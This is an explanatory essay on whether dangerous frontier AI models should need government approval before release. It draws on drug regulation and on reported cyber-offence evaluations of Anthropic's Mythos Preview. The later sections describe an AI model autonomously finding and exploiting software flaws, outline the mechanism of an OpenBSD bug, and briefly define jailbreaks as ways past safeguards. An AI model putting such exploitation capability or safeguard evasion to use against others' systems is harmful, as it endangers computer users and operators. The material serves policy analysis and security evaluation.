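# Should a frontier AI model that its developer calls dangerous need government approval before release?

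## The question and the terms it uses

Approval before release requires a company to test a product, give the results to a public authority and wait for permission before selling it. Governments regulate new medicines this way. Since 2023, some researchers, politicians and AI executives have proposed regulating the most capable AI models the same way. The proposal stayed mostly theoretical until 2026, when developers began to report that their own models could break into computer systems with a skill that few human experts have.

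The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer it to the public. The *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, says that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that wide availability might help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. No US statute required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public, and a footnote in the *System Card* says that the company's written safety policy did not require it either.

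According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public less than three months later, with protections meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Anthropic may well have been right both times, but it judged the risk to other people's computers by its own standard, and no US statute clearly gave anyone else the power to overrule it.

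OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the first launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, regards this as government approval in practice, though no statute requires it. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast recorded two months before, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory. Congress has not yet passed a law granting that authority. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals at the start of December 2026 that would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

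### Models and how people reach them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some of the policy literature also includes potential danger in the definition. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, and they conceded that this was too imprecise to write into a regulation. The first definition is better where the danger is in dispute, because it leaves open whether a given frontier model is dangerous.

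A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access. Its customers type into an app or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether.

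Other developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the models' weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. If a regulator mistakenly approves a model sold through an API, it can still order the developer to switch it off, but it can stop the release of an open-weight model only before the weights are published. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run and retrain it outside the regulator's control. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that a licence for release might not be enough, and considered also requiring a licence to develop the model.

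"Release" can also mean several things. General release makes a model available to any paying or registered user. Restricted access lets only selected and identified users run it, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Flaws, attacks and safeguards

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the mistake to break in. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix because the software's maker has only just learned of it or, more often, does not know about it, so even users who install every update are exposed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. A model's cyber-offence capability is its ability to carry out a whole attack, from finding the vulnerability to building the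 exploit and breaking in.

Much of that chain is useful to honest people. A bank's engineers looking for weaknesses in their own software need the same list a thief would want. Specialists call such a capability dual-use. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that automated searching for vulnerabilities might eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. That condition matters a great deal, because a regulator that blocks a release keeps the model from both groups.

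Developers use safeguards to try to serve one group and stop the other. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Safeguards restrict the use of a capability without removing it. Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. A jailbreak is any way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying in April that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before its users could safely have models of this class at scale.

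By late 2026 Anthropic was selling similar capability in two forms. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes generally available Fable models, whose safeguards block or limit their performance in risky areas, and a separate route by which security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. A regulator asked to approve "a model" would therefore be assessing a combination of model, safeguards and users, and might sensibly approve one combination and refuse another.

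### Four things called licensing

The word "licensing" causes a good deal of confusion in this debate, because people use it for at least four arrangements.

Government approval sometimes means a licence for the firm rather than for each model. Banks in the European Union need a licence to operate, which a supervisor can revoke, but they don't need permission for each loan. An AI developer could similarly be licensed on the strength of its security and testing practices, then release models without seeking approval for each one. Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. Some proposals would license neither the developer nor the model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license outside organisations to verify developers' work, while developers would register and report incidents, according to a July summary,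 Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

Under product approval, the regulator examines every new product before sale, even if the firm is in good standing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and model it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In their definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Many laws include only the required tests or only the power to block. Some make firms test and report but give the regulator no veto, and others restrict entry to a market without requiring tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two parts reinforce each other, because a regulator that needs particular results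 to reach its decision has a reason to dictate how firms run their tests and the leverage to do so.

A developer that only has to notify the government or publish information still decides whether to release its model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Such laws can give the public and the state a great deal of information about a model, but they do not require a regulator's consent before its release.

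Liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured party sues and the company pays if the court finds it responsible. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft in which Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval coexists with liability and other controls in many industries, so a good argument for one is not automatically an argument against another.

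The question is about product approval, in which the government both tests a model and can veto its release. This is slightly narrower than a power to block, which lets a company launch unless an official intervenes in time. If the law requires approval, the company may not launch until an official agrees, so it has to wait if the agency is slow or short of staff. Of the three proposals before Congress, Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, though they judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest overall. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

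### Where the proposal came from

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, traces comparisons between algorithms and drugs back to at least 2017, but the proposal for frontier models took shape in 2023. On 16 May of that year, three witnesses testified before a Senate subcommittee, as recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, but said he did not have the models of that day in mind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, in which the developer would have to show why the benefits outweighed the harms. One of his examples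 was software whose cybersecurity risks he thought an outside agency should examine first. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and doubted the need for a new agency, although she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They set out a licence to deploy as one option, comparing it to the rule that companies can sell drugs only after proper testing, but they reserved it for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could be excessive for the systems then in existence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a regime, names other early supporters, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

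### The argument in four premises

Most of the 2023 proposals called for government approval only if models became dangerous enough. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 led many people to think this had happened. But a model's danger does not by itself show that a government should have a veto over its release, and the argument for a veto needs four premises.

1. Developers' own restraint is not dependable enough.
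2. A public body can tell which releases are too dangerous.
3. Blocking or delaying those releases prevents more harm than it causes.
4. The government will use the power for that purpose.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each has serious opponents. For example, even a regulator with excellent judgement would add little if companies already held back every model they should. If the regulator could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one, it would do harm despite good intentions.

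Marcus told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He pointed to OpenAI, which had promised at its founding to work free of any need for financial return but seven years later was, in his words, "largely beholden to Microsoft". The Mythos case seems to count against him, since Anthropic gave up sales that neither the law nor its own policy required it to give up. A supporter of approval can answer that Anthropic may not hold back voluntarily next time, and that other companies may not either. One company's conduct over a few months is too little evidence to settle whether voluntary restraint is reliable.

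Carpenter and Ezell are most doubtful about a regulator's ability to judge frontier models. A drug agency examines an identifiable molecule, knows most of what is likely to go wrong and can measure it with established statistics. With a frontier model, it is hard even to define the product, and the harms may be so uncertain that nobody can assign them probabilities. Cyber-offence may be one of the easier areas to assess, because an exploit aimed at a test machine either works or fails, but it is much harder to measure how much damage the same skill would do if the public had access to it.

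People who agree that a model is dangerous still disagree about whether blocking it would do more harm than releasing it. Defenders can't use a blocked model to find flaws, and a competitor, perhaps in another country, may release something equivalent in the meantime. AI Now quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call proposals of this sort a recipe for "technological stagnation". Willison, who was among those shut out of Mythos Preview, thought giving trusted security teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". These views are closer than they sound, because Willison was judging one company's decision about one model, while Thierer and Chilson were judging a permanent system covering many.

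AI Now warns of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government involvement, accept that even a competent regulator can strengthen established companies. Sceptics can point out that the head of one of those companies was among the first to ask for licences. A government could also use its veto over releases against a developer it dislikes for reasons unrelated to safety.

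Approval has two main alternatives, and the first premise is in effect a comparison with them. One is a voluntary framework, in which a developer accepts tests, limits or government reviews without a legal duty to do so. Frazier and Ball have proposed a version in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would "kick the tires" of a new model before release. The other is restricted access, which Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview. A developer can restrict access voluntarily, as a substitute for approval, but a regulator could also impose the restriction as a condition, letting security teams use a model not yet approved for general sale.

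## How drug licensing works, and what it has cost and prevented

American drug law lets some patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved, and it lets the FDA approve a drug on condition that only certain doctors prescribe it. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" often leave out these provisions and refer only to the ordinary route to approval for general sale, which begins years before a company asks to sell the drug.

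### From the first human test to the pharmacy

A company that has tested a promising drug on animals needs the FDA's permission before testing it on people. It files an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to this stage, reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can let the trials begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments meant to improve the trial. A guide on file with the California Courts adds that an ethics panel, usually at the hospital or research institution, must also approve the plan. The FDA can therefore stop a drug well before the company seeks to sell it. Anderljung and colleagues considered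 a similar early check for AI, in which a developer would need a licence to develop a model before the licence to release it.

Human testing then normally runs in three phases. In Phase I, researchers look for side effects and a tolerable dose, mostly in healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they give the drug to people who have the disease, to learn more about its safety and get early signs of whether it works. Phase III trials are large enough to show whether patients benefit. They also supply most of the safety data, because rarer side effects may not appear in a small group.

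The table below combines the FDA's figures for the size of each phase with typical durations from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and success rates from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | People in the trial | Typical time, 2011–2020 | Share that succeed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 28% |
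| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Application and review | None | 1.3 years | 92% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 programmes that enter Phase I ends in an approved drug, where a programme is one drug for one disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the sample at 10,954 programmes and the rate three years earlier at 7.9%. Most failures happen before the company asks for approval, so these rates don't measure how often regulators refuse drugs. Often the drug doesn't work, and Norstella notes that companies also drop drugs that are unlikely to earn a return in a crowded market. Companies that do apply nearly always win approval in the end.

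The median time from the start of clinical development to its end rose from 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) to 10 years in 2025 (IQVIA, *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes this to longer trials, slow enrolment of patients and longer gaps between trials. The FDA's review accounts for only about an eighth of the total in the table. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the main financial cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments before the decision. The speed of an approval system for AI could also depend more on whether the required tests took days or years than on how fast the regulator worked.

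How much testing the FDA requires is unsettled. Under the usual standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in two. Two successful trials were the norm from the 1960s, although Congress loosened the rule in 1997 (BioPharma Dive). In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner and one of his senior officials announced that a single trial, backed by other evidence, would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) argues that knowledge of how a drug acts in the body can now partly replace the second trial, which may cost 30 to 150 million dollars.

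FDA practice had already changed. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. But Makary resigned in May, and BioSpace's *Makary’s reforms will live on at FDA even as leadership turns over* could not establish whether the one-trial default would remain after he left. In July his acting successor said that two other journal articles by the same pair were not statements of policy, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Representative Diana DeGette complained that companies plan many years ahead and need formal guidance. So even after six decades, a regulator with well-developed statistical methods can leave companies unsure what counts as enough evidence.

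When its trials are complete, the company submits a New Drug Application, which must report every study of the drug and includes a proposed label (the official instructions for use). The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the review team then has six to ten months. Specialists examine the sections in their own fields, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. If difficult questions remain, the agency may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative. A senior official makes the final decision.

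Drug reviews took much longer before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, averaging 21 to 29 months according to Pharmacy Times (2025). The act let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Such fees could contribute to regulatory capture by making an agency too friendly to the companies that pay them.

The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining what is wrong with the application. The company can then run more studies, appeal or give up. Approval covers only the uses on the label, but doctors can legally prescribe the drug for other purposes, so even a strict regulator does not fully control how a drug is used after sale.

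The FDA continues to oversee a drug after approving it. Companies must report harmful side effects, and the agency can require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. These powers matter because trials before approval miss some harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

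### Exceptions to the ordinary route

In 1988 more than 1,000 people, including AIDS patients, gathered at the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Four years later the agency created accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

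Drugs with accelerated approval tend to finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Some of that difference probably comes from the drugs themselves, since a treatment with a large, early effect is easier to test.

The weakness of this route is that the regulator has much less leverage to get the promised evidence once the company can sell its product. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large follow-up trial reported in 2019 found that it did not work, but the FDA did not remove it from the market until 2023. Post-approval studies are often late. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg followed all 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 post-approval study commitments. Their sample covers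 a single year of approvals, and some of the remaining studies may have needed more time.

Through expanded access, a patient with a serious disease can seek an unapproved drug if they have no good alternative and cannot join a trial. The patient's doctor asks the company for the drug, and the FDA decides whether treatment may go ahead. The FDA agrees to nearly all such requests, but it cannot make the company supply the drug.

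Emergency use authorisation works on a much larger scale. After the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it, the FDA may allow the use of an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. This standard is far lower than that for ordinary approval. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a Covid-19 treatment, then revoked the authorisation in June because of new evidence against the drug. This quick decision did less damage because the agency could reverse it within three months. Americans received the first Covid-19 vaccines under emergency authorisation that December.

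A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) applies to drugs that are useful but too dangerous to sell in the normal way. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require these programmes in 2007. The mildest require the company only to send out information. The strictest confine a drug to specially certified doctors and pharmacies, and may require patients to enrol and take regular tests. Allucent's *What to Expect Following Your Marketing Application Submission* places discussion of a REMS at a meeting late in the review, when the reviewers have learned most of what they will about the risks.

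Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, is now sold in the United States under a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Only certified doctors may prescribe it, only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests. The standard example of a drug worth blocking is therefore also one that a regulator has safely let some people use. A REMS is the nearest thing in drug law to the restricted access that Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, except that Anthropic could have ended its restrictions at any time.

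### How sure a regulator should be

These routes differ mainly in how much doubt the FDA will tolerate, and a simple rule shows what the right amount depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *B* its benefit if it is safe and *H* its net harm if it is not. If the regulator approves the product, the expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected harm is *pH*. If it refuses, there is neither. Approval is therefore the better choice when

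(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose a safe product would bring a benefit of 1 and a harmful one would do a net harm of 9. A regulator should then approve a product if its chance of being harmful is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Approving a product with a 5% chance of being harmful, for example, brings an average gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

Real officials may not weigh benefit and harm equally. When an approved drug kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but nobody can tell which patients a delayed drug would have saved. Critics call the deaths from delay the FDA's "invisible graveyard", a phrase that Out of Control uses in arguing against approval for AI models. Suppose this pressure makes the regulator weigh visible harm three times as heavily as it should. *H* becomes 27 in its calculation and the threshold falls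 to 1/28, or about 3.6%, so the regulator now refuses the product with the 5% risk. Refusing a hundred such products would, on average, prevent 45 units of harm and give up 95 units of benefit.

A regulator can also err the other way, by underestimating *p* or *H*. The formula is only as reliable as its inputs. For a drug, *B* and *H* are at least both about health, and often about the same patients. An AI model could help a bank secure its software and also help a criminal rob a different bank. People may reasonably disagree about both *B* and *H* for such a model, and the threshold would change a lot depending on who is right.

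### What the veto makes companies do

The rule treats *p* as fixed, but tests can change it, and Daniel Carpenter's account of approval regulation is largely about who has a reason to run them. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA and built some of the mathematical models of how such agencies work. He and Ezell argue that a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company itself would need before launching a product. If the regulator can refuse permission, the company has to run tests it would otherwise skip.

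To illustrate this with the same numbers, suppose a company receives the whole benefit of its product but pays for only a third of any harm. For the company, *H* is 3 instead of 9, so it would launch any product with less than a 25% chance of being harmful. Without a regulator, it would launch a new product with a 15% chance and do no further testing. A regulator with a 10% threshold would refuse that product, so the company looks for a test that might change the regulator's mind. Suppose every safe product passes the test and half of all harmful products fail it. If the product passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 8%, and the regulator approves it. If it fails, the company learns that the product is harmful before launch, instead of finding out after customers have used it.

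The overcautious regulator with the 3.6% threshold would still refuse after one pass. A second pass on an independent test of the same quality would lower the risk to about 4%, so it would refuse again and approve only after a third. A regulator that fears blame may therefore show its caution less by refusing products than by asking for more tests. An outsider who saw only its final decisions would think it rather lenient. The FDA's veto could have a large effect despite its 92% approval rate, because companies know the standard and abandon many weak products before filing.

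In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) says that whether more testing is better depends on the particular requirements and on how far the information is a public good. Trial results can help doctors and rival companies as well as the firm that paid for them, and the firm has little reason to count the benefits to others when it decides how much to test. But trials cost money, and patients have to wait for the results.

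The second incentive comes from a company's later products. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich drug company depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this dependence gives it a strong reason to behave well, because a good reputation with the regulator can make approval more likely and faster. A company caught hiding data about one drug may have more trouble getting its next five approved. The incentive should be weaker for a firm with a single product and no plans for another.

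This is a theory about incentives, and Carpenter describes his models as simplifications. In one of them, built with Michael Ting, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but everyone can see every experiment. Real companies hold some trial records that the FDA never sees. If a company could test its product privately and report only the good results, the veto would give it a reason to hide bad results as well as a reason to test, which is why drug regulators put so much effort into inspecting trial sites. It is a separate question whether a regulator could watch AI developers as closely.

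### The evidence on lives and new drugs

Thalidomide is the strongest case for checking products before sale. A German company began selling it in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in around 10,000 children. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking the American applicant for more. The drug never went on general sale there, but the FDA counted 17 affected children born in the country. Some of their mothers had taken samples that the applicant had given doctors as an experimental drug.

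Under the 1938 drug act, which was the law when Kelsey reviewed the application, a company could start selling a new drug without approval if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey had to keep declaring the application incomplete to restart the 60-day period. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring FDA approval before a drug could be sold and, for the first time, proof from well-controlled studies that it works.

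Supporters of approval often cite thalidomide and the 1962 law together, but the two support different conclusions. A stubborn reviewer kept thalidomide out using only a power to block it. Under a busier or more trusting reviewer, the drug would have gone on sale by default, which is a good argument for making companies wait for approval. The case isn't much of an argument for the law's new requirement to prove effectiveness, because thalidomide worked as a sedative and the problem was its safety.

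The economist Sam Peltzman criticized that requirement in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs the industry would have introduced without the law, then compared the prediction with what happened. New drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, a drop his model did not predict. He found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, as it would have if the law had mainly kept out useless ones. He estimated that the law's net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

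Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that counting new molecules gives a trivial variation on an old drug the same weight as a major advance. They also objected that Peltzman measured benefit by what people bought, because buyers cannot take account of a danger they don't know about. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a better comparison, between the United States and Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. The productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. The law therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

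Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, are the usual example of deaths caused by slow drug approval. One of them, propranolol, reached European patients in 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for any use until 1968, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Out of Control reports estimates that delays to these drugs cost thousands of lives a year, without naming the studies. The best-known figure comes from William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, who estimated in the 1970s that a related drug called practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other beta-blockers turned out to be effective and reasonably safe, and some Americans surely died because they could not get them, though how many is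 much less certain.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what standard of proof would do the least harm for each disease. They used American data on how much death and disability each disease causes to compare the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one. They expressed the standard as the chance that an ineffective drug passes the trial, which differs from *p*, the chance that a given product is harmful. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

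An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the figure at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It also found no sign, in published descriptions of the FDA's faster approval routes, that the agency adjusts its statistical threshold to the severity of the disease.

These results only partly fit the theory that regulators act to avoid blame. Fear of blame should make the FDA too strict for every disease, but Isakov and colleagues found it too strict for some and too lenient for others, as one would expect from applying the same threshold to all of them. Their calculation holds the supply of candidate drugs fixed, but if the FDA accepted a one-in-four chance of a false positive, companies would have a reason to submit drugs they now abandon. Carpenter's theory covers this response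 and suggests that the best thresholds are somewhat stricter than the ones calculated.

The 1992 fee law offers further evidence because it sped up reviews without abolishing them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the harm was at most about 56,000 years of life, counting all the damage from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the old delays had lost more years of life than they saved. But in the same year Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later. Faster review can be better on average and still push officials into some approvals that they should have delayed.

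## What it means for a developer to call its model dangerous

The law requires FDA approval for all new drugs, so the FDA does not have to decide which ones are dangerous enough to need it. Most proposals for AI would cover only the most dangerous models, so somebody has to identify them first. The developer is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic wrote at the time that capabilities like Mythos Preview's make AI models "dangerous in the wrong hands", and it published much of the evidence behind that judgement.

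### What Anthropic measured

Security researchers often test skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. By April these had become too easy to be useful. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a harder test, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

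Those scores alone would hardly have justified keeping the model from the public. The gap was much larger when Anthropic asked both models to turn flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in version 147 of Mozilla's Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Starting from those crashes, each model had to make the old version run code that the model chose. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

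The test was easier than attacking a real user, because Anthropic had removed the sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Nearly all of the 181 successful exploits also relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four different bugs in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

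Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause, from tier 1 (a simple crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). In roughly 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6's most severe result was a single tier 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully up-to-date programs.

The researchers then had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws, with an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The oldest flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and was 27 years old. When a computer running OpenBSD sends data, the receiving computer reports which parts have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated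 one number as both below one limit and above another. The code could not handle that result safely, so the machine would crash.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that as the price, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A flaw's age is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Perhaps their most worrying observation is that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

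Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it will let readers confirm later that the reports existed in April. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic projected from this that it had found thousands of other serious flaws, but it had sent the contractors the bugs that already looked most severe, so a smaller share of the rest may prove serious.

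The measurements improved in May. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that no public benchmark in April had been hard enough to capture what Mythos Preview could do. It gave the model's results on two new benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and keeps V8's sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 using 21 of these flaws. No other model with the same tools took full control using any of them. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and, in its basic form, leaves such defences off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

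### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

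Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there.

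A month later the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Anthropic's partners had been using this newer version since April, so the institute's first report had understated the capabilities of the model in use. A regulator that tested an early version could make the same mistake.

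The fullest independent review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Many people had thought the two models were equal, partly because some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

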